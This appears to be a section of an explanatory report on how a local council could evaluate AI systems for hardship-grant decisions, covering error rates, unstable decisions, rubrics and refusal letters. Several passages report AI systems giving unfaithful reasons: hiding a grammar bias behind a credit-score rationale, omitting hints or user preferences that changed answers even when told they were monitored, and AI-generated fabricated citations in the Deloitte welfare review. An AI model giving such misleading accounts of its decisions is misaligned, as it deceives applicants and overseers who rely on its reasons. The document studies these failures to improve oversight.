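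The material a system consults can matter as much as the model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model that received past cases along with each new one. On 42 cases that the model sometimes approved and sometimes refused, its approval rate was about 13 percentage points higher when the past cases were marked as approved than when they were marked as refused. On the 44 cases it always refused, the past decisions had no detectable effect. If the council's system looks up earlier decisions, adding a year of new ones could change its recommendations, and a test sample of clear refusals would not show this.

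### Comparing a gate with the old process

A gate that meets its target may still be worse than the process it replaces. The council should ask whether more of its decisions will be right than when officers made them all. Tan derives a lower limit for this gain:

*gain ≥ share admitted × (old error rate on the admitted cases − gate error − gap between test and requirement)*

The gain is the increase in the share of all decisions that meet the real requirement. Gate error is the share of admitted cases that fail the written test, for example because the system misread a payslip. The gap is the share of admitted cases that pass the written test but fail the real requirement, as with the household whose landlord is replacing the cooker.

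The council's gate lets 7,000 of 12,000 applications be granted automatically. Suppose 0.5 per cent of these fail the written conditions, and another 1.5 per cent meet them but come from applicants who aren't in serious hardship. If officers used to get 10 per cent of applications wrong, the change seems to prevent at least 7,000 × (0.10 − 0.005 − 0.015) = 560 wrong decisions a year.

That calculation uses the wrong figure for the officers. Their 10 per cent error rate covers all 12,000 applications, including those with debts, irregular wages and family crises. The gate admits only the simple ones, and officers may have been wrong about just 1 per cent of those. With that figure, the result is 7,000 × (0.01 − 0.005 − 0.015) = −70. The council can no longer claim an improvement, and it may be making up to 70 more wrong decisions a year than before. Comparing a gate's error rate on easy cases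 with people's error rate on all cases makes the gate look better than it is.

It is easy to make this mistake with published error rates. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) puts the payment error rate in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, at 10.62 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. If a state's software had an error rate of 3 per cent but handled only households with one steady wage, the state would need to compare that rate with caseworkers' error rate for the same households, rather than with the overall rate.

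The council could find out before it switches by having officers decide a random sample of the applications the gate would admit, without seeing the AI system's output. A second officer would review their decisions. The gap between the test and the requirement is harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether each household was in serious hardship, and sensible people may disagree.

The formula gives a lower limit because some gate errors are harmless. For example, a misread payslip might lead the system to pay a household that is slightly over the income limit but in desperate need, which breaks the written rule but serves its purpose. A deterministic gate that works correctly has zero gate error, and the gain then depends on the share of cases the gate admits, how often officers used to be wrong about those cases, and how well the written test matches the requirement.

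The formula also assumes that officers do as well as before on the cases the gate rejects. They might do better because they have more time for each file, or worse if the AI system's rejected draft influences them. To avoid that influence, the council could hide the draft until the officer has reached a view. The comparison makes sense only for recurring decisions, because nobody can calculate an error rate for a choice the council will make once.

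### Work that has no reliable test

Organisations that see AI do well on checkable work may expect it to do equally well elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and their point is that the progress is uneven.

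Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. An accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, adds that the agents' own automated reviews had found many of the problems the original authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

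Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this kind of work too. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, they can overstate or understate what AI does in practice because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. The council shouldn't infer from a system's perfect record on income calculations that it assesses hardship well.

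For some decisions, waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. If the council closes a day centre and the building's roof collapses a month later, the closure will look wise, even if nobody had considered the roof. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes depend partly on events outside the decision-maker's control. Luck tends to average out over thousands of similar decisions, but not in a single one. It is often impractical to have experts agree on the right choice in advance. For a one-off choice, the council can examine the evidence people had and the reasons they gave, which again requires judgement.

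Other results arrive too late to be useful. The council might give hardship grants partly to keep families out of debt two years later. By the time it knows whether a system chose the right families, it will probably have changed the model, the policy or both. It could measure something sooner, such as rent arrears after three months, but that would be another written test that might not match what it wants.

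### Refusals that nobody tests

When the council pays a grant, it can find out later whether the household was eligible, but when it refuses one, it usually doesn't learn what would have happened if it had paid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they select for further tests.

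Appeals provide some of the missing information, but not a representative sample of it. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available to older Americans, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in 2024, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals and that 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a role.

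If every successful appeal counts as a mistaken refusal, at least 9 per cent of all refusals were mistaken. If everyone who didn't appeal would have won, the figure would be 98 per cent. The appeals can't show where in that range the true rate lies, because the people who appealed may have had stronger cases, better advice or more energy. A later KFF analysis of 14 companies' data for 2025, reported by LeadingAge, found that 67 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals were overturned, but again few patients had appealed.

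An insurer that counted refusals as correct unless someone overturned them would conclude that it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A council that calibrated a statistical gate this way would make the same mistake. If Ms Reed was too busy arranging a funeral to complain, the council would record its decision to refuse her as correct in the sample.

This problem has partial remedies. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for the clear cases. For the uncertain ones, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, while accepting that these are imperfect. It also mentions a method that uses differences between decision-makers. If the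 council assigns files at random and one officer is more generous than another, the generous officer's extra grants show what happens to the kind of applicant the stricter one refuses, but not to applicants both would refuse.

The council could also draw a random sample of refusals each month and have a second officer decide them from the original documents without seeing the first decision. Fifty files at 45 minutes each would take about 38 hours. The second officer might be wrong too, but the sample would include people who never appealed, and the council could still pay anyone it had wrongly refused.

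## Polished output without a stable decision rule

The council can estimate how often its AI system is wrong by checking a random sample of decisions. The sample won't show whether Ms Reed would have received a different answer if she had described her savings in other words. A system can do well on an accuracy test and still treat two people in the same position differently, and both may get letters that clearly explain their results.

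### Polish, accuracy, stability and faithful reasons

*Polish* is how clear, fluent and well organised an output is. *Accuracy* is whether its facts and result are right. A *decision rule* links the facts of a case to an outcome. It is the rule a person or system follows in practice, whether or not it is written down. The rule is *stable* if the outcome stays the same when irrelevant details change, and changes as the policy says when relevant ones do. The reasons given in an output are *faithful* if they are the ones that produced the outcome.

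Polish is no longer a reliable sign of the rest, and an output can have any one of these properties without the other three:

| Property | An output that has only this property |
|---|---|
| Polish | A courteous, well-argued letter wrongly refuses an applicant and blames her savings. Her spelling tipped the result, and the same facts in tidier English would have won a grant. |
| Accuracy | A garbled note rightly awards a grant. It gives high rent as the reason, although rent played no part, and half of all reruns end in refusal. |
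| Stability | Under a policy that refuses anyone with more than £500 in savings, the system refuses Ms Reed every time, though she is in serious hardship. Its barely readable notice blames her income. |
| Faithful reasons | A clumsy notice wrongly refuses an applicant "because form in capitals". That was the real cause, and the same form in ordinary type would have passed. |

Each property needs its own test. Anyone can see polish by reading the output. To test accuracy, the council has to compare the output with a known right answer. To test stability, it has to rerun the case, both unchanged and with changes. To test a reason, it has to change the fact cited in that reason and see whether the outcome changes too.

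### The same files in five wordings

Suppose the council takes 200 old files whose correct result is clear and prepares each in five wordings. The facts stay the same, but one version is formal, another has spelling mistakes, and another mentions the applicant's savings before the broken cooker. The system makes a recommendation for each of the 1,000 versions. It gets 4 files wrong in every wording and gets 20 others wrong in just one wording.

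There are 4 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 40 wrong recommendations, an error rate of 4 per cent. But the recommendation depends on the wording for 20 of the 200 applicants, or 10 per cent.

An ordinary accuracy sample would include each file once, in whatever wording the applicant used. If each wording were equally likely, the sample would contain 4 + 20/5 = 8 errors on average, again 4 per cent. A system that was wrong about the same 8 files in every wording would get the same score, even though no applicant's result would depend on wording.

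The two systems need different remedies. If the council ran every file in all five wordings and took the majority result, it would correct all 20 wording-dependent files and halve the error rate to 2 per cent. This method would correct none of the other system's 8 errors.

The council can also find unstable files without knowing the right answers. If the system produces both a grant and a refusal for the same file, a person needs to look at it, whichever is correct. In cases like Ms Reed's, the council can't measure the system's accuracy until somebody settles whether funeral savings count, but it can check whether the system treats them the same way each time.

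With only 200 files, the true share of wording-dependent results could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 15 per cent. That range covers only the five wordings tested, and a file that gets the same result in all five might get a different one in a sixth. At 10 per cent, the results of 1,200 of the year's 12,000 applicants would depend on how they wrote. If spelling mistakes tended to lead to refusals, the people refused would often be those writing in a second language or without help.

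### How stable AI decisions are

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare leading language models to a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a difficult custody case by tossing a coin. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeal courts in which one judge had dissented, so each side had a serious argument. An AI model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then gave the same text to three models 20 times each, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

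Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. Most of the instability was specific to one model, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. None of the analysis was unsound, but the model had weighed the arguments differently. On one question, for example, it upheld a restriction on commercial speech when it concluded that the restriction went no further than necessary, and struck it down when it concluded the opposite. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to reject it.

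The test was deliberately hard. The judges themselves had disagreed, and one different answer in 20 was enough to count as instability. Routine questions would probably produce steadier answers. The models tested date from 2024.

More recent tests vary how a case is presented. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, compared pairs of résumés in both orders and found that all four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Scores responded to differences in qualifications better than other formats did, but the same score meant different things from different models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate, and that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones.

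*Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank people for help with homelessness. The rankings had almost no correlation with official scoring systems, and sometimes a negative one. A council therefore can't assume that a general-purpose model will rank people according to the council's priorities. The mismatch doesn't prove the models wrong, because an official score may itself be a poor measure of need.

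*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single success rate hides whether an AI agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task or receives slightly different instructions. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows 15 agents on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability. The *Key Findings* from this work report that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while reliability improved only slightly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were generally more reliable than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and sensitivity to rephrased instructions varied widely between models. The findings predate the newest models, which may be steadier, so a council would have to test the particular model it plans to use.

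### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes two versions of a loan application with the same finances, among them an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584. The model rejected the version full of grammatical errors and wrote in its reasoning that the credit score was too low. It approved the version in flawless English, emphasising the applicant's low debts and stable profession, and did not mention grammar in either explanation.

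One pair can't prove that grammar made the difference, because the model might also have given two different answers to identical text. But the credit score can't explain the difference, since it was the same both times. A rejected applicant might have improved her chances more by correcting her spelling than by spending a year raising her credit score.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that changed the result. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Anthropic used this method in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it switched answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

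Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. That rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

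These higher figures don't show that models have become more honest about their reasons since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, but Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the standard for what counted as acknowledging them was probably looser. Even within Young's study, a different scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

Applicants to the council would see only the letter, which may leave out things the reasoning acknowledges, so an officer who checks only the reasoning could miss what the letter omits. A rough keyword count in Young's study found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The gap might be smaller for the council, because a refusal letter needs more explanation than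 a multiple-choice answer.

Influences that arrive in documents are harder to trace. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received signs of what the user would prefer to hear, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Some of these signs were plain summaries, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing histories from which the model had to infer the preference.

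When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record that decision in their reasoning if the preference came through a tool instead of a message, and less likely if they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The measure is strict, because it doesn't count reasoning that mentions a preference without stating an intention to follow it. But the council's system would get nearly all its information about Ms Reed from raw documents, and these models' reasoning was least complete when they worked from such documents.

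Written reasoning can also stay much the same when the conclusion changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave for opposite answers to the same question with the reasoning they gave when they answered the same way twice. The pairs of reasoning for opposite answers were 96 per cent as similar to each other as the pairs for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning was significantly less similar when its answer changed.

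Some reasoning deserves more trust. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. The steps the system writes out for a complicated income calculation may therefore be a better guide to its result than three fluent paragraphs about hardship.

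### What polish costs an organisation

Work that looks finished can leave its recipient to do the thinking. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) named such work "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. The underlying survey covered 1,150 American desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve.

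BetterUp, a coaching company that carried out the research with a Stanford laboratory, puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee a month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the monthly cost falls on the 40 per cent or so of employees who receive workslop. If every employee bore it, the annual total would be over $22 million.

Many of the people who complain about workslop probably send it too. In their follow-up article, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report that 53 per cent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or poor. They attribute this to staff being overstretched and managers giving vague orders to use AI. The preprint *Workslop* describes a separate survey of 962 desk workers with similar results. In that survey, 38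 per cent had received workslop, 52.7 per cent had sent some, and dealing with it took recipients about 3.4 hours a month.

These are people's own estimates, and a recipient may wrongly blame AI for a colleague's bad memo. The figures also don't measure how much time people lost to poor work before they had AI. But they do identify extra work that is easy to miss, because a sender who finishes a report in ten minutes looks productive even if three colleagues then spend an afternoon repairing it. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly warns, based on a theoretical model, that productivity statistics can overstate an organisation's gains if AI moves work to other people instead of removing it.

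A government can pay for such a report without noticing its faults. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare claimants. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the following month a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about its references. The correspondence released by DEWR (2025) lists two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages. It also gave a real article the wrong title and cited it to support a point about system design, although the academic said that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

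The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. It refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

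Deloitte corrected the references and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed, and the department said that the substance of the review remained. They may well be right, since the findings could rest on the code analysis and other evidence. But if the findings stayed the same when sources were removed, they did not depend on those sources. The references had made the argument look better supported than it was, and readers would need to know what evidence the findings rested on to assess them.

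### How caveats disappear

A report can also mislead without containing anything false. Suppose an analyst writes, with moderate confidence, that one option performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After two rounds of summarising, an executive reads only that the analysis found this option to be the best. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss of conditions and doubts "qualification attrition". Even if each person or system summarised sensibly, the executive may approve something that the original analysis did not support.

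The same thing could happen to the council's test of five wordings. The officer who ran it might report that the system was wrong in 4 per cent of runs, that changing the wording changed the result for 10 per cent of applicants, and that nobody had tested handwritten forms. A briefing for the head of service might keep the error rate and mention "some variation". The councillors who vote on the system might then read only that it is 96 per cent accurate. That is true of the runs, but it omits the effect of wording and the lack of tests on handwritten forms, the two facts most likely to change their vote.

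Hill argues that AI can make the loss of caveats worse by producing more intermediate summaries more quickly, all of which look complete. He accepts that caveats disappeared before AI existed. He also points out that length isn't the cause, since a short summary can keep the condition that matters and a long report can bury it.

Hill's account is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens, though practitioners describe similar problems. The law firm Freshfields warns that AI drafts of investigation reports may overstate findings when the evidence supports only a qualified conclusion. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead at a software company describes AI meeting notes that left out assigned tasks and listed passing remarks as tasks. Some colleagues had also become less involved in meetings because they expected to rely on the notes, which leaves fewer people able to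 correct the notes.

Hill suggests that researchers compare successive versions of a recommendation and record which assumptions and doubts remain. They could also ask the person who approved it to state the main reasons for it and its conditions, then compare the answer with the original analysis. The council could do both for an important decision in an hour or two. If the councillors couldn't say which applicants the system had not been tested on, the briefing would have failed, even if it was well written.

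### Testing for a stable rule

The simplest test of a decision rule uses paired cases, which differ in only one respect. Before running them, the council writes down what each change should do:

| Change to Ms Reed's file | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in her note | Same as before |
| Put the bank statement before the form | Same as before |
| Give her a name more common in another community | Same as before |
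| Reduce her savings from £600 to £150 | Grant, under the councillors' conditions |
| Raise her income above the limit | Refusal, which an officer must confirm |
| Change the funeral to a wedding | Unclear until the council settles its policy |

A system that refused everybody would pass every test in which the result should stay the same, so the council also needs tests in which the result should change. The last row has no expected result, but it is useful because it shows the council a question its policy leaves open.

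Officers have to read the altered files before using them. If someone rewrites "I am keeping the money for my father's funeral" as "I may need the money for a funeral", the facts change as well as the style, so a different result might be reasonable.

A single rerun isn't enough to test whether a detail affects the decision. If the system refuses an unchanged file in three runs out of ten, one refusal after a change of spelling doesn't show that the spelling caused it. A few reruns can also miss occasional instability. If a system gives a stray answer in 10 per cent of runs, five runs will all agree about 59 per cent of the time, 20 runs about 12 per cent and 30 runs about 4 per cent.

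In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The model gave the wrong range for that number in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator suspected that the labels "max" and "min" in the code were misleading the model. When the labels were changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 response.

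The same method can test the reason in a refusal letter. If the reason given is Ms Reed's savings, the council can change the figure in her file to £50 and run it again. An approval would support the stated reason, while another refusal would show that her savings were not the only obstacle. They might still have been enough for a refusal on their own, so the council would need to vary other facts as well.

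Running the case again is also more dependable than asking for a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found many of the explanations in their study compelling but expected some to be partly wrong, so they relied only on the measured effect of each change. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI predict which changes would matter. A complete investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

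### Settling the decision before drafting the letter

Tests reveal an unstable rule but don't replace it. One remedy is to separate the decision from the writing. The AI system first extracts the facts from the file and marks where it found each one. An ordinary program then applies a written rule to those facts. The AI drafts the letter only after that, using the result and the part of the rule that produced it.

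A *decision table* is a convenient form for such a rule. It lists combinations of conditions and gives a result for each. Suppose the councillors have decided to exempt money saved for a family funeral. For applicants who meet all the other conditions, their table might begin like this:

| Savings | Purpose of the savings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | Any | Grant |
| £200 or more | Family funeral, leaving under £200 for other uses | Grant |
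| £200 or more | Any other purpose, or none stated | Officer decides |

Gaps are easier to find in a table than in a paragraph of policy. This table has no result for someone who has £1,000 in the bank, £600 of which is for a funeral. Software can search for missing or conflicting combinations before they affect an applicant, and the council can add a row that sends all remaining cases to an officer.

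Because the program takes the result from the table, the council knows which row produced it and can check that the letter gives the same reason. Young describes a related technique in which a model translates a question into a small program that works out the answer. The program's steps are therefore guaranteed to be the ones that produced the answer, but the technique doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program. When an officer decides a hardship case, the nearest equivalent is for the officer to record the result and the main reason before opening the AI's draft.

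Even with the table, the system can still extract facts inconsistently. If it finds the funeral in a formal letter but misses it in a hurried note, it will place two applicants in the same circumstances in different rows. But the council can now run the five wordings and compare the extracted facts to see where the difference arose. If the system went straight from the file to a finished letter, officers would see only that the result had changed.

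### Inconsistent people and consistent mistakes

Officers are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to hold software to a standard that people have never met. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe how much professional judgements vary when they ought to be the same. They measure this with a *noise audit*, in which several people judge the same cases independently. At one insurance company, executives expected the premiums that two underwriters set for the same case to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

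This objection is a good reason to measure both the officers and the system. The council could give 40 files to five officers who don't confer, which would take about 100 hours at half an hour a file, and run the same files through the system in five wordings. It could then compare how often two decisions on the same file disagree. In the earlier example, 20 of 200 files had one odd result out of five. For each of those files, four of the ten possible pairs of results disagree, so the overall rate of disagreement is 20/200 × 4/10 = 4 per cent. If two officers disagreed on about 12 per cent of files, the system would be more consistent than they are.

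However, equal rates of disagreement may not be equally fair. If the council assigns files at random, everyone has the same chance of getting a strict officer, but a system that reacts to spelling puts the same people at a disadvantage every time they apply. The council should therefore look at who loses from the variation and where officers disagree, as well as how much variation there is. If most of the disagreement concerns money set aside for family events, adding a rule to the policy would help more than training officers.

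Consistency can also make some decisions worse. Suppose the system gives the right result for a file in 40 per cent of runs. Taking the majority of five independent runs would make the results more consistent, but would lower the chance of a right result to about 32 per cent. A written rule can give the wrong result every time. A £500 savings limit would pass every test of spelling, order and names, but would always refuse Ms Reed. Paired cases can't expose that fault if the council takes its expected results from the same limit. Someone has to ask whether the limit identifies people in hardship.

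Even so, a consistent mistake is easier to trace than an intermittent one. Officers could look for something shared by the four files that the system got wrong under all five wordings. If the system had mistaken four-weekly payslips for monthly ones in all four, a single correction to the income calculation would fix those files and those of later applicants paid the same way.

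## Writing down what good output is

Software that applies a £500 savings limit perfectly will still refuse some people in real hardship, so the council has to decide what a good result is before it can test for one. It has to do the same for its letters. "Write a clear and fair refusal letter" is a *requirement*, a statement in ordinary language of what an output must achieve. Two officers could both accept this requirement and still disagree about which letters meet it. To check letters consistently, they need *criteria*, which are written tests that each stand in for part of the requirement. They also need a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output.

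Formal standards call for criteria but leave their content to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, includes a control under which an organisation documents how it will verify and validate a system and specifies the criteria for doing so. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to real use and documenting any risks that cannot be measured. Neither document sets out what a refusal letter should contain or what share of letters must pass. An auditor could therefore confirm that the council had criteria and followed them, even if the criteria were bad.

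### Starting with the person who will act

In Microsoft's design guidance, *Decide what to evaluate first* recommends starting with outputs that people use to decide or act, where a failure could lead them to take the wrong next step. If an officer refuses Ms Reed, she will use the refusal letter to decide whether to appeal, what evidence to send and whether to look for the £400 elsewhere. A charity adviser may also read the letter, and whoever hears the appeal will read it.

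Listing these uses makes it easier to see what could go wrong. If the letter doesn't mention her savings, Ms Reed may send more payslips, which won't help. If it gives the wrong deadline, her appeal may be rejected unread. And if the officer never saw her note about the funeral, even a clear letter will mislead her by making the refusal look carefully considered.

People often apply a standard of this kind without writing it down. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2023 with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers usually found drafting easier than making an AI draft defensible enough to send to a client, which meant checking it against professional standards, finding real sources when the AI system's references failed, and deciding which tasks to keep away from AI. A careful worker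 can do this alone, but a colleague can't apply the same standard unless somebody writes it down.

The council's next step is to collect real letters. It might take 60 old refusals, including some that led to complaints and, because most refused applicants never appeal, some that nobody challenged. Officers mark each one as fit or unfit to send and add a sentence explaining why. One of the unfit letters might read:

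> We have carefully considered your application. Unfortunately, you do not meet the criteria for an award at this time. We appreciate that this will be disappointing.

The letter is polite and contains nothing false, but Ms Reed could not act on it. The officers' reasons for rejecting letters like this one are the first draft of the criteria.

The order of the checks also matters. Microsoft's *Define good output quality* separates whether an output is grounded in the available information from how well it supports the task. In its example, meeting notes record that a team discussed delaying a launch but made no decision. An AI summary lists the delay as a decision and assigns Alex to update the plan. The summary looks more useful than the notes, and a reviewer who scored usefulness first might prefer it. Under this approach, the summary must be corrected before reviewers assess its completeness,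 relevance, usefulness and transparency about uncertainty.

The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* is more specific about checking facts. It tells staff to verify names, dates, numbers, quotations and references to laws and policies, and to look for contradictions within long answers.

Both documents take the source material as given. But a refusal letter reports a decision that may itself be bad, so the council's standard has to cover the decision as well as the letter.

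### How experts write criteria

Medicine has some of the most detailed written criteria for AI output. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI answers in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader records whether the answer met it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The physicians wrote criteria for answering a particular person because a good reply to a parent with a feverish baby has little in common with a good reply to someone asking about vitamins.

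The council can't write new criteria for each of several thousand refusals, so it needs more general ones, but it can still follow the experts' rules for wording them. *RubricArmor* (2026), which describes a method for improving rubrics, requires each criterion to check one thing, contain the facts needed to apply it and avoid overlapping with the others. A criterion such as "the letter is accurate and explains how to appeal" breaks the first rule, because a letter might be accurate without explaining how to appeal. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) adds that any answer that meets every criterion in the list must be a good one. An officer can test this by trying to write the worst letter that would still pass. *RubricArmor* similarly uses AI-written answers to find defects in a rubric, and makes sure that the revised version still accepts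 other correct answers.

Concrete examples help reviewers apply a criterion as its writer meant it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that examples improved agreement between human and AI graders by 3 to 4 per cent on yes-or-no criteria. When an AI model expanded the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples of its own, agreement fell by 15 to 20 per cent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing AI-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of AI graders by 27 per cent on average. An AI system can still help by suggesting a first list of criteria. In a small study from 2024, eight of nine software practitioners found that an AI tool's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. The council could use such suggestions, as long as officers cut them down and wrote the final wording.

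OpenAI took a different approach to measuring office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts ranked the AI system's work against a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Because the experts had no rubric, they could reward things that nobody had thought to write down, such as a sensible layout.

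This kind of comparison would help the council choose between two AI systems, but it wouldn't help an officer decide whether to send a letter, because the better of two letters may still be unfit to send. Later work has restored the criteria. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks covering 36 more occupations, each with its own grading rubric.

### A standard for the refusal letter

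After sorting the officers' reasons, the council might arrive at this standard:

| Part | Criterion | Type | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The officer opened the original documents behind the main reason | Must pass | Software, from the case log |
| Decision | The officer's note responds to every circumstance the applicant raised | Must pass | Officer |
| Decision | The main reason is a condition in the published policy | Must pass | Officer |
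| Letter | The main reason is the one the officer recorded | Must pass | Officer |
| Letter | Any other reason that would have been enough for refusal appears too | Must pass | Officer |
| Letter | Every fact about the applicant matches the file | Must pass | Software and officer |
| Letter | The appeal details are correct | Must pass | Software |
| Letter | The applicant can see what evidence, if any, would change the result | Must pass | Officer |
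| Letter | Clarity | Graded 1–3 | Second officer, on a sample |
| Letter | Tone | Graded 1–3 | Second officer, on a sample |

The deciding officer checks each letter against the officer's criteria before it goes out, and a second officer rechecks a sample. The rule about other reasons prevents futile appeals. If Ms Reed's income were also over the limit, a letter that mentioned only her savings would encourage an appeal she couldn't win.

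A letter that passed might read:

> We have refused your application for £400 because you have £600 in savings. You told us that these savings are for your father's funeral. We counted them because we had no evidence that you will have to spend them on the funeral. An estimate or invoice from the funeral director could change our decision. You can appeal until 14 March.

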